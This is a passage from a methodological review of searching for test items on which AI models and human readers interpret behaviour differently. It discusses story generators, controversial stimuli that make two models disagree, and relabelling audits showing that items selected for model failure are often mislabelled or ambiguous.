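*Conflict* is the detector's confidence that the story contains the kind of clash described above, and *depth* measures how deeply the beliefs are nested. The last three terms depend on the density of deceptive actions, how often characters communicate, and how many changes over time matter to a character's final belief. Scoring a story this way takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with about 14 seconds for a large model.

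OSCToM's reward formula includes neither the target model's answers nor human answers. A story in which Sarah lies to Mark about what David told her can earn a high reward even if every current model understands it perfectly, or if half of all readers can't follow it. OSCToM therefore searches for complicated stories, and a researcher would still have to find out which ones models and people read differently.

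Some terms in the score directly reward the auxiliary demands that Hu and colleagues warn about. Srishty and colleagues aimed for final stories that scored above 0.85, but a story without deception can score at most 0.85, even with full marks on everything else. A story about a simple misunderstanding between honest people therefore can't meet the target, although it might be the sort of case that people and a model read differently.

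Srishty and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that if the scorers overrate stories that are complex in form but weak in content, the generator may learn to produce stories that only look difficult. They recommend stronger human or model-based audits in future versions, but report no human validation of the stories or the answers. This is a serious gap because Llama turns the final action lists into prose, and a similar step in ExploreToM lowered human agreement from 99% to 89%. OSCToM's stories also include beliefs nested four deep, and people's answers about these are likely to be less reliable.

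The paper's evidence of success comes from training a model on the stories. The trained model, OSCToM-8B, scored 76% on FANToM, a test about who knows what in conversations, and Srishty and colleagues compare this with 0.2% for ExploreToM's trained model. The comparison is misleading because the two papers almost certainly scored the test differently. Llama 3.1 8B without this training scored 66% in Srishty and colleagues' results but 0.3% in Sclar and colleagues'. A fairer estimate of the improvement is 10 points, and on Hi-ToM the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one (65.3% against 67.8%). Even a large improvement would not show that the stories contain genuine splits, since training data can be useful without them.

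A scorer that takes little compute can still be useful if researchers keep checking it. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes searches that begin with a neural network's rough estimates. At regular intervals, they run a sample of their scenarios in the full simulator, add the true results to the training data and retrain the network. The estimates improve in the areas the search is exploring, where errors would matter most. For OSCToM, this would mean regularly testing the target model on the highest-scoring stories and asking people about some of them.

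### A robot that picks the wrong bottle

The searches so far deal with what characters believe, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for situations in which a robot wrongly infers what a person wants from how they move. The person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bottle. The robot has to infer which bottle they want and help them reach it. The person is simulated, so the program has the correct answer.

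The most damaging scenario is easy to find but of little use. If the simulated person keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, the robot will fail, but so would any observer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted varied failures, including some with sensible users, so they used MAP-Elites, a *quality-diversity* algorithm that looks for the best example of each of many kinds instead of the single best one overall.

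MAP-Elites sorts scenarios into an *archive*, a grid whose axes are properties chosen by the researcher. In one experiment, the first axis was the distance between the bottles, and the second was how far the person's path strayed from a straight line:

variation = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃² + *d*₄² + *d*₅²)

Each *d* is a sideways error of up to 5 centimetres at one of five points along the path. Another experiment replaced this axis with an estimate of how consistently the person moved towards the goal.

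The algorithm starts with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, moves the bottles and the path slightly, and simulates the result. The new scenario goes into the grid cell that matches its properties if that cell is empty or the robot takes longer than in the scenario already there. A run ends after 10,000 scenarios, and each filled cell then holds the worst case found for that combination of distance and error.

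| Experiment | Random sampling | Optimising for the worst case | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and consistency, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and path error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and path error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

The figures are the share of the grid that each method filled. Random sampling did poorly because it rarely produces extreme combinations. For example, a path is nearly perfect only when all five errors are close to zero.

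Unsurprisingly, the robot often went for the wrong bottle when the person steered very erratically. The more interesting failures were in the part of the grid where the person steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood directly behind the other and the person wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there, even as the person kept steering towards the far one.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's model of what people want. The software assumed a constant cost while the arm was far from a bottle and a falling cost once it came close. When the arm was near the first bottle, the robot therefore judged that bottle a much more likely goal than the second. When they removed the falling part of the cost, the robot reached the right bottle. Knowing the right answer in advance had helped them find a specific faulty assumption about people, which most of the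 language-model studies don't do.

The archive also helps with the problem of selecting bad items. A search that keeps only the worst failures will fill up with erratic users whose goals nobody could infer. In the archive, those cases stay at one end of an axis, and a researcher can look at the other end, where the person's behaviour is clear. This works only if the axes capture the right properties. Neither axis described whether the bottles were in line, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that pattern by replaying individual scenarios.

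The simulated person is a more serious limitation. The program weakened the joystick input as the arm approached each point on the planned path, so the robot's own movement could cancel it out. When the researchers simulated the strongest possible push, the arm came free. A real user would probably push harder after a few seconds, and might find the robot annoying without being permanently stuck. The researchers reproduced some scenarios with a real arm and joystick, so the fault isn't confined to the simulator. But they were recreating failures they already knew about, so these tests are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into them.

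### Knowing the goal and knowing how people would read it

In the joystick study, the correct answer is the goal that the program gave to the simulated person, which isn't always the goal an observer would infer. Suppose the person wants the left-hand bottle but steers so badly that the arm heads for the right-hand one. The robot chooses the right-hand bottle, and the program records a failure. If people watching would have made the same choice, then the robot read the behaviour as they would, despite the recorded failure.

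The bottles in a line are a better candidate. In the study by Ying and colleagues, when Alice walked past the silver trophy, people concluded that she wanted the bronze one further on. They might also infer that someone who reaches the first bottle and keeps steering forward wants the second. This is a guess, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis didn't ask anyone to watch the scenarios and say what the person wanted.

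Dana's story has the same difficulty. A program could decide that Dana is avoiding Tom, simulate her taking the stairs, and mark "habit" as wrong. But after seeing her take the stairs every day for a month, most readers would probably say "habit" too, because the story doesn't reveal her motive. We can use the hidden motive to check whether an observer guessed correctly, but not whether a model and a person guess alike.

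An archive could still help organise a search through versions of her story. One axis might be the number of days she has taken the stairs, and the other how well she gets on with Tom. Each cell would hold the version with the largest gap between the model's reading and people's. That would show roughly where people switch from "avoidance" to "habit" and whether the model switches at the same point. But a run as long as the robot experiment would produce 10,000 stories, which would require 200,000 readings at 20 readers per story.

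## Making two models disagree and then asking people

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, used a program that searches for inputs on which two models disagree. The search needs no answer key, and people judge only the finished inputs rather than every candidate.

### Why disagreement is enough

Suppose model A labels a handwritten figure "7" and model B labels it "3". If people clearly see a 7, a 3 or only a scribble, their answer counts against at least one of the models. A program can therefore search for such disagreements without a reference answer. A *controversial item* is one that a researcher selects or builds so that two models give conflicting answers.

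To find a mistake using only one model, researchers have to know or assume what people see. If a program alters a picture of a 3 until a model labels it "7", the model is wrong only if people still see a 3. Researchers usually assume that they do as long as the alteration is tiny. After a larger alteration, people may see a 7 too, in which case the model is right. If two models give the same picture contradictory labels, at least one of them is wrong, however much the picture has changed.

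The program still needs a score to tell it how strongly the models disagree. Golan and colleagues assign each model an answer, such as 7 for A and 3 for B, and in the simplest version of their score take the smaller of the two probabilities that the models give to their assigned answers. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead minimise a sum:

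*L*(*x*) = −log *p*_A(*y*_A | *x*) − log *p*_B(*y*_B | *x*)

Here *x* is the item, and *y*_A and *y*_B are the assigned answers. *L* gets close to zero only when both models are nearly certain of their assigned answers. The table shows both scores for four invented versions of the Dana story, with "habit" assigned to A and "avoidance" to B.

| A's probability of "habit" | B's probability of "avoidance" | *L* (lower is better) | Smaller probability (higher is better) |
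|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.01 |

The scores rank the middle two rows differently. *L* puts the second version ahead of the third, although B probably doesn't even favour "avoidance" in the second. But *L* improves whenever either probability rises, so a search can make progress by raising either one. Reznik and colleagues used *L* to guide the search and the smaller probability to choose among the results.

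### Pictures that nobody recognises

Golan and colleagues first tried the method on nine models that classify handwritten digits. Each image began as random noise, and the program adjusted its pixels until two of the models confidently assigned it different digits. Thirty people then looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit.

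The model that best predicted their ratings was a *generative* one, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only learning to tell the digits apart. But on the ordinary digits alone, it predicted people's ratings less well than the standard classifiers did. A second experiment, with seven models and small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a similar result. So controversial items can separate models that look alike on ordinary material, but the model that does best on them may not be the best at predicting people's judgements on other material.

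Given two standard classifiers, the program often produced images that looked like noise to people but that one model confidently classified as a 3 and the other as a 7. Both models are wrong about such an image, but it reveals little about where people and models place the boundary between a 3 and a 7. Standard classifiers learn to distinguish digits from one another, not from noise. One model was also trained on pictures without digits, but it still had this problem.

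A search over text could go wrong in the same way. If A answers "habit" and B answers "avoidance" to a garbled paragraph about Dana, we learn that both models give confident answers to nonsense, but we don't learn how they interpret people.

### Changing a sentence one word at a time

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to come across, and compared their choices with those of nine language models. The models included GPT-2, BERT and simple tables of word frequencies, and all were far less capable than current systems.

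The search starts from a natural sentence *n*. It tries to make the sentence less probable for one model (the rejecting model) without making it less probable for the other (the accepting model):

minimise log *p*(*s* | rejecting model), subject to log *p*(*s* | accepting model) ≥ log *p*(*n* | accepting model)

The program picks one of the eight positions and searches a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that lowers the first probability most while meeting the condition. Then it moves to another position. It stops after eight attempts in a row without an improvement.

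One search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning." With GPT-2 as the rejecting model and ELECTRA as the accepting one, it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys." With the roles reversed, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling." The two models disagree about which new sentence is more probable, so asking people to choose between them can show which model better matches human judgement.

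Golan and colleagues also looked for controversial pairs among existing sentences, because pairs chosen at random had shown no meaningful differences between the models. The kind of pair made a large difference to how well people agreed:

| Pair of sentences | Pairs on which at least 9 of 10 people agreed |
|---|---|
| Two natural sentences, chosen at random | 52.2% |
| Two natural sentences on which models disagree | 36.6% |
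| A natural sentence and a rewritten version | 67.6% |
| Two rewritten versions | 60.0% |

If people had no preference, they would agree this well on about 2% of pairs. The paper gives 1.1% because it counts only one of the two sentences as a possible winner. All four figures are far above that, but selecting natural sentences for model disagreement lowered human agreement by about 16 points. This is a familiar problem with selecting for disagreement. Models disagree on some pairs because neither sentence is clearly better, and people disagree on those pairs too.

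Rewriting raised agreement, probably in part because it damaged the sentences. GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", and all ten people chose the second. That is a real failure of GPT-2, but stories this garbled are of little use in a search for readings of behaviour. The search had a constraint meant to keep each new sentence plausible, but it relied on a model's own probabilities, which are what the search exploits.

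### Searching only among image-like pictures

Reznik and colleagues dealt with the noise problem by letting the program change only the inputs to an image generator, not the pixels. The generator, BigGAN, had learned from photographs to turn a list of numbers and a category into a picture. The program controlled 128 of these numbers, plus two more that set the mixture of two categories, for example lion and golden retriever. It had to keep the 128 numbers within the range typical of BigGAN's training, because outside that range the generator might have produced noise.

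The search used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. In each of up to 500 generations, it drew 22 candidate lists of numbers, used BigGAN to make the pictures, and computed *L* from the classifiers' output probabilities. It then moved its sampling towards the candidates with the lowest *L*. Unlike the pixel search, this procedure needs only those probabilities, so it would also work on a closed commercial model that reports them.

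The researchers took four image classifiers, all trained to resist tiny adversarial changes, and made them disagree in pairs. They used three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered pairs of categories, for a total of 1,008. Every image contained something like an object, although some of the objects were hard to name. Sixty people each saw 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two assigned categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

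| Predictor | How often it matched individual people |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images built against them | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four classifiers, on images built against other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other participants, on all images | 85.9% |

### How well could any model do?

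No model can match every participant if the participants disagree. The *noise ceiling* is the best agreement with individual people that any predictor could reach. For a lower estimate of it, researchers predict each person's answer from the majority of the others. If eight of ten people choose "lion", the majority of the other nine is "lion" whichever person we leave out, so the prediction is correct for eight of the ten. For an upper estimate, Reznik and colleagues included each person's own vote in the majority, which raised the figure for all images to 88.1%.

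People mostly saw the same thing in the images, so ambiguity can't be the main reason why the classifiers failed to predict their answers. If every image had divided people evenly, the lower estimate of the ceiling would have been about 50% and the upper one about 62%, both much lower than the actual figures. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten participants agreed (45.3% to 54.5%). When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them about 93% of the time.

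The study's design partly guarantees the 50% figure. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. Their scores must therefore add up to 100%, and the average across the four classifiers must be 50%, including on the unanimous images. A single classifier could still have scored well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one classifier's preferences, that classifier matched their choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. Among real people, the most uneven pair split the choices 58 to 42, which wasn't a significant difference.

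The 17 further classifiers provide better evidence of a general gap, because the design did not fix their scores. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images came from searches that targeted similar classifiers.

People also had to choose between two categories, even if they saw neither a lion nor a retriever. Ten people could therefore agree on a label only because the other one fit worse. The confidence ratings make this an unlikely explanation for most of the result, but a "neither" option would have tested it directly.

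For finding genuine splits, the individual images matter more than the averages. If all ten people see a lion, their answers show which one of the two classifiers is wrong. The raters are also fresh by design, since nobody saw an image until the search had finished.

### A different generator, a different winner

Restricting a search to realistic items can affect which model performs best. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six neural networks as models of how similar two faces look to people. The networks had the same architecture but different training. One learned to recover the settings of a 3D face generator from its pictures, and others learned to identify faces, classify objects or reconstruct images.

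This search built whole sets of faces and used a different score from *L*. The program treated each network in turn as the true model of people, simulated its answers, and adjusted the faces so that the best rival network would predict those answers badly. Every face came from the 3D generator, and thirty people judged each set. The controversial faces singled out a best network, the one trained to recover the generator's settings, whereas random faces and faces spaced evenly by similarity did not.

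Golan and colleagues pointed out that this network had an advantage because it had trained on pictures from the same generator. A larger study, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), supports their caution. It tested the same six types of network with 864 people and added a second generator that makes photorealistic faces. On those faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. With all the conditions combined, three networks tied for first, including the earlier winner.

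A template for the Dana story is also a generator. If it varies only how often she takes the stairs and how long Tom has worked there, a model that handles routines well may look good at reading people in general. Two templates that vary different details would reduce this risk somewhat.

### Two motives for Dana

No published study seems to have written stories to which two models assign opposite motives and then asked people which motive fits. Kriegeskorte says in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an August 2026 interview from the Zuckerman Institute, that the approach could apply to many processes besides vision.

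Related methods already work at the scale of current language models. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) selects the instructions on which two models' responses differ most in meaning and then asks people which response is better. This saves human effort, but a preference between two responses doesn't show how either model interprets a character.

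In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write more than 300,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, and compared how twelve models responded. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of them. Disagreement between models is evidently easy to find, so the hard part is finding the cases that people read clearly. The study tested what models do, not what motives they see in others, and other models judged the responses. High disagreement often pointed to a fault in the developer's written rules. All five OpenAI models broke or arguably broke OpenAI's rules on 5.1% of the requests that divided them, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that were ambiguous or contradicted one another. A search for stories that divide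 models would similarly turn up ambiguous stories.

For Dana's story, the procedure would need a target model and a partner. The program assigns "habit" to the target and "avoidance" to the partner, and later swaps them. A third model proposes changes to one sentence at a time, which should keep the story more readable than replacing single words would. A separate check removes contradictions such as the locked staircase.

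Many commercial models don't report probabilities, but the program can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model gives its assigned answer in *k* of *n* fresh conversations, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is a usable estimate. The simpler *k*/*n* would make *L* infinite whenever a model never gave the assigned answer. Language models, unlike the image classifiers, can give different answers to the same input, so some of the best-scoring stories will have scored well by chance. Both models should therefore answer the finished stories again before any people see them.

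Suppose the search returns "Dana has taken the stairs every day since Tom joined the company." The target answers "habit" and the partner answers "avoidance". Readers can choose either of these, another motive, or "can't tell". If nearly all readers answer "avoidance", people and the target may read the story differently. If nearly all answer "habit", only the partner has misread her. If most say she is trying to impress Tom, both models have misread her.

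We learn little about either model from a story that divides readers evenly, however confident the models are. The sentence study suggests that such stories could be common when the search produces natural text. How many readers are needed to recognise them is a separate question.

The model being tested has to be one of the two in the search. In the image study, the four classifiers matched people far more often on images designed to make other pairs of models disagree, so testing a model only on other models' controversial items can miss its worst errors. The other model in the search can be weaker. In the sentence study, even a weak model could help expose sentences that a strong one wrongly accepted, but when one model is weak, most of the disagreements will probably be its mistakes.

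### Errors that both models share

The search discards a story if both models answer "habit", even if people would answer "avoidance". The whistleblowing study contains a likely example. All five models rated the physician's wish to help others higher when he reported the fraud, while people's average rating hardly moved. If two models both named "helping others" as his main motive, the search would discard the story, although both might differ from people.

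A score based on the size of the ratings might still catch this case. In Wu and Dreher's data, the increase was more than five times as large in gpt-oss-120b as in Llama 3.1 8B. A search for large differences between models could return the story, and the human answers would show that both models' ratings were too high. But this works only because the models exaggerate by different amounts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, models often choose the same wrong option, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. Two of the strongest current models might therefore be a poor pair for finding what they both get wrong. It is better to pair models from different developers, with different training.

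Comparing more than two models also helps to find disagreements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Comparing all 15 would therefore have found a disagreement on nearly every question that any of them missed, even though many pairs would have agreed on the wrong answer.

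Legal questions may be an easy case, because models can learn the correct answers from legal texts. Even a large group of models may not include one that reads a motive as people do. In the sentence study, Golan and colleagues left the search for failures common to all models to future work. The whistleblowing result came from the simpler method of giving the same story to people and to all the models, whether or not the models disagreed.

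## What relabelling shows about the items a search returns

When a search returns a split, people have to judge the item again to find out whether the model or the answer key is wrong. The best evidence from this kind of rechecking comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one official label each, because two separate teams have relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set.

### Fifty thousand photographs, labelled again

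*Hard or Mislabeled?* used these relabellings to find out what a failure screen collects. It ran 103 image classifiers on every photograph and tried hundreds of screens. Some screens kept an image if a single classifier got it wrong. Others required errors from many classifiers, or from one classifier on several different crops of the image.

The main results rely on ReImageNet, a relabelling in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. An official label counts as wrong if none of the boxes contains the object it names. By this test, 11.1% of all the images have a wrong label, as do 28% of the images that ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, gets wrong. The 66 classifiers in the main group, which were trained on ImageNet's own labels, all get the same 1,892 images wrong. Of the 1,833 with a clear verdict, 61% have a wrong label.

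Another 26% of the images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may simply have identified one of the others. Only 11% are the hard photographs that someone might run this screen to collect. They have a correct label and show a single object, and none of the 66 classifiers correctly identified anything in them.

According to the second relabelling, ReaL, 69% of the survivors have wrong labels. Its raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, so they could miss objects that no model had identified. For 14% of all images, the two relabellings differ on whether the official label is right. The share of wrong labels among the survivors therefore depends on who does the relabelling, but it is well above half in both.

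A strict screen finds wrong labels about as well as a method designed for that purpose. That method picks the images whose official labels the classifiers are least confident in. When it picks as many images as the screen kept, 58% of them have wrong labels.

### A curve for the error rate

The identity *pc*/*f* gives the share of bad items among the survivors, but only if we know *c*, the share of bad items that survive. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that on ImageNet *c* depends on *f*, the share of all items that survive, in a fairly regular way:

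*c* ≈ 1.30 × *f*^0.53

When a stricter screen halves the number of survivors, it removes only about 31% of the wrongly labelled ones, so their share rises by a factor of about 1.4. Putting this into the identity gives:

share of wrong labels among survivors ≈ 1.30 × *p* / *f*^0.47

ResNet-50 fails on 23.5% of the images, and the formula predicts that 28.5% of those have wrong labels, compared with a measured 27.6%. For the screen that selects only images all 66 classifiers fail on, the formula predicts that 68% have wrong labels, which is too high. Its average error across the 462 screens used to fit it is 1.4 percentage points.

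Predicting screens that had no part in the fit is a better test of the curve. For 36 of the other classifiers, which were of two different kinds, the predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points for each kind. These screens used the same photographs, so the result shows that the curve carries over to new models, but not to new items. The next table has harder tests. The predictions come from slightly different versions of the formula for different types of screen.

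| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four classifiers fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one classifier fails on 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one classifier fails on ten crops, choosing among 200 classes | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-v2: one classifier fails | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-v2: at least 50 of 66 fail | 33.5% | 42.8% |
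| ImageNet-v2: all 66 fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The first three rows apply the rules behind published benchmarks to ImageNet's own photographs. The large miss for ImageNet-A comes from the short list of classes, as explained earlier. The last three rows use new photographs, and the curve is much too low for strict screens in those rows. A researcher with a new set of items could expect a strict screen to raise the error rate, but would have to check a sample to learn by how much.

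Most of the items a search returns can be mislabelled even when the collection has few wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, yet one of the strictest screens left 13 images, 7 of which had wrong labels. The classifiers almost never failed on correctly labelled images, so the screen returned few of those. The same could happen with simple stories given to a very strong language model.

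### What is this man doing?

Ambiguous items probably matter more than wrong answers in a search for different readings of behaviour. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also looked at ambiguous items, using VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. The study calls an official answer *disputed* if fewer than five of the ten gave it. The official answer is disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of those that all six tested models missed. The ImageNet curve predicted shares like these to within 1.6 percentage points on average.

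One question was "What is this man doing?" Two of the ten people gave the official answer, "dissecting worm". Others wrote "cutting specimen", "examining" or "looking at something". A model that answered "examining specimen" was marked wrong, although it hardly misread the man's behaviour.

Some of these disputes are only about wording, since "dissecting" and "dissecting worm" count as different answers. Among the questions that all six models missed, the official answer was disputed for 79% of the open-ended ones but only 1% of the yes-or-no ones. Having people choose between "habit" and "avoidance" would remove disputes about wording, but they could still disagree about Dana. Even when a model also got credit for any answer that at least three people had given, 77% of the questions that all the models missed still had a disputed official answer.

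### Two collections that stayed clean

Two published benchmarks built from model failures don't show the expected problem, and both had people check the items after the search.

ImageNet-A's builders collected web photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and then people picked out clear pictures of single objects. For *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one annotator relabelled 200 of the published images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet overall. Among ImageNet's photographs of the same 200 classes, keeping only those that ResNet-50 got wrong, with no human selection afterwards, raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24%.

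Selection by hand is the obvious explanation for the difference, although the web photographs may also have had fewer wrong labels to begin with. The evidence is also fairly thin, because the share of wrong labels would be 37% if all 60 undecided images had wrong labels. In a test with known answers, the annotator had also accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels.

The other exception is AdVQA, which has fewer disputed answers than VQA v2. Two further people judged whether each question could be answered from the picture, a third broke ties, and the builders kept only the questions that at least two people judged answerable. AdVQA also has fewer disputes among open-ended questions alone (19.7% against 33.4%), so a larger number of yes-or-no questions can't explain the whole difference. But the two sets use different photographs, so we can't be sure the check was responsible.

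Checking doesn't always work this well. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed from ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images it takes from ImageNet have no correct answer among those it accepts. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear images, which may work better than removing doubtful ones, but two benchmarks aren't enough to establish that.

### How strict should the search be?

*Hard or Mislabeled?* also tested the 36 other classifiers only on the images in a screened set that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else. These classifiers average 79% on the full set of photographs.

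| Classifiers that had to fail | Images kept by the screen | Images confirmed | Accuracy before the check | Accuracy on confirmed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 694 | 28% | 50% |
| 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 444 | 22% | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 41 | 7% | 25% |

The confirmed images are still hard, so the search remains useful after checking. The strictest screen takes about 46 checks to find one confirmed image, compared with about 11 for the loosest. If human judgements are the main constraint, it may be better to search less strictly and check more of the images returned, although the confirmed images from a looser screen are easier.

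AI checkers would be cheaper, but the two the study tried, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave uneven results. The study counted a label as wrong only if both models marked it wrong. On ImageNet-Hard's images from sources other than ImageNet, they caught about two thirds of the wrong labels that the annotator had found. On ImageNet-A, they caught 1 of 14. A model that checks stories about Dana might also misread them the same way the target model does.

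### Stronger filters, less agreement

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar pattern in text. They studied AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. A language model, called the adversary, first turns each example into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only those numbers, and removes the test examples that enough of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy examples remain.

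Phang and colleagues ran the procedure with 18 adversaries on four datasets. Two, MNLI and SNLI, are about language inference. The other two are multiple-choice sets about everyday situations, including SocialIQA, which asks about people in short social scenes. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of MNLI test examples. None scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary.

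MNLI and SNLI have five annotators' labels per example, so the researchers could check how well people agreed about the examples that remained after filtering. Agreement fell steadily as the adversary got stronger, but it stayed high for the examples that AFLite removed in its first pass. Stricter selection alone can't explain the fall, because stronger adversaries didn't consistently leave fewer examples in these two datasets. Stronger models seem to get more of the clear examples right, so a larger share of the remaining examples is contested, much as in the earlier arithmetic for an improving model.

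The contested examples might be ambiguous, mislabelled or easy for people to get wrong, and Phang and colleagues note that low agreement isn't necessarily noise. Models' scores on SocialIQA fell as the adversary got stronger, but they didn't measure human agreement on it, so we can't tell from the study whether people disagreed more about the social questions that remained.

Filtering also changed which models looked best. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries pushed the scores into such a narrow range that a few examples could change the order. On SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to do better, but the exact order depended on the adversary. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, when the adversary was based on the same pretrained model. So stories selected because one model misreads Dana in them can't show that it understands people less well than other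 models do.

### Audits of social benchmarks

More recent audits cover social questions, but none repeats the ImageNet experiment. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues had two researchers review each of the 1,954 questions in SocialIQA's development set. They found faults in 576 (29.5%), including unclear wording, confusion about who did what, and answers that real people would be unlikely to give.

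The published scores show what we would get if we selected only the questions that models failed, although nobody had selected these questions that way. The last column below follows from the other two and the number of questions in each group.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on sound questions | Share of errors on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 49% |
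| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 63% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 72% |

Of the questions about people's feelings and actions that o1 got wrong, more than seven in ten were faulty, compared with about four in ten for GPT-3, a much weaker model. The image classifiers showed the same pattern. Both shares may be too high. Some of the faults are only grammatical, and the researchers used models' answers to help them spot problems, so they may have looked harder at questions that models missed.

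An earlier study, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur and colleagues, 2024), avoids that weakness. People rated how plausible each answer was without knowing what any model had said, and each person saw only one of the three answers to a question. On 28 of 125 SocialIQA questions (22.4%), the answer with the highest average rating wasn't the official one. One of these questions asks how Ash will feel after passing a test on the second attempt. "Proud" got the highest rating, but it wasn't the official answer.

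The scores imply that 12 of GPT-4's 21 errors (57%) were on questions of this kind. That is close to the 63% in the table, although the two studies used different methods and slightly different versions of GPT-4. But when people saw all three answers together and had to choose one, they picked the official answer 71% of the time on these doubtful questions. So whether a question looks faulty depends partly on how you ask people about it. Readers of Dana's story might likewise rate "habit" and "avoidance" as equally plausible but mostly choose "habit" when they have to pick one.

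Changes meant to make a benchmark harder can also introduce faults. De Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, checked IntentBench, a set of questions about videos of people interacting. Its builders had replaced easy wrong options with correct answers to other questions about the same video. In some cases, the official answer was then "Yes" while another option was "Yes" followed by a reason.

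de Vries and colleagues removed 192 of the 2,356 questions they checked, including 57 with replaced options. One model scored 75% on the altered questions, compared with 85% when the original options were restored. The 57 broken questions make up 4.5% of the altered ones, so they could explain up to 4.5 points of that drop. The audit may have missed others, because the reviewers started with the most suspicious questions and stopped after 300 sound ones in a row.

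Program-written stories can also have labelling errors. Mousavi and colleagues found wrong official answers to 50 of 600 questions in ToMi, a set of generated false-belief stories. About 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct but less specific than the official answer, for example naming the room instead of the container in it.

By contrast, the 249 *Jev-ToM* questions mentioned earlier were all ones that the tested model had previously answered correctly. Selecting for success seems to have kept out wrong answer keys but not ambiguous questions, since the only problem people's answers revealed was that some questions had no majority answer. Running the same check on the 1,554 questions the model had missed would test more directly what selecting for failure collects.

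### From labels to motives

The basic arithmetic applies to motives as well as to photographs, but we can't infer the size of the effect for motives from its size for photographs. It varied even between sets of photographs, and when Vendrow and colleagues checked models' errors on older benchmarks by hand, the share caused by faulty items ranged from 0% to 93%.

Relabelling images also works because annotators can check each label against the picture. If the official label is "lion", they can look for a lion. Dana's story contains no comparable fact about her motive, so a second panel can only show how more readers interpret her behaviour. Their answers can show that the first panel was too small or unusual, but not that a reading shared by most people is false. VQA v2 is a closer comparison because its answers come from what people say, but its annotators can still see the man and his specimen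 in the picture.

When 66 classifiers all reject an image's label, the label is usually wrong. But if the label describes a motive, the models may all be making a mistake that people don't make.

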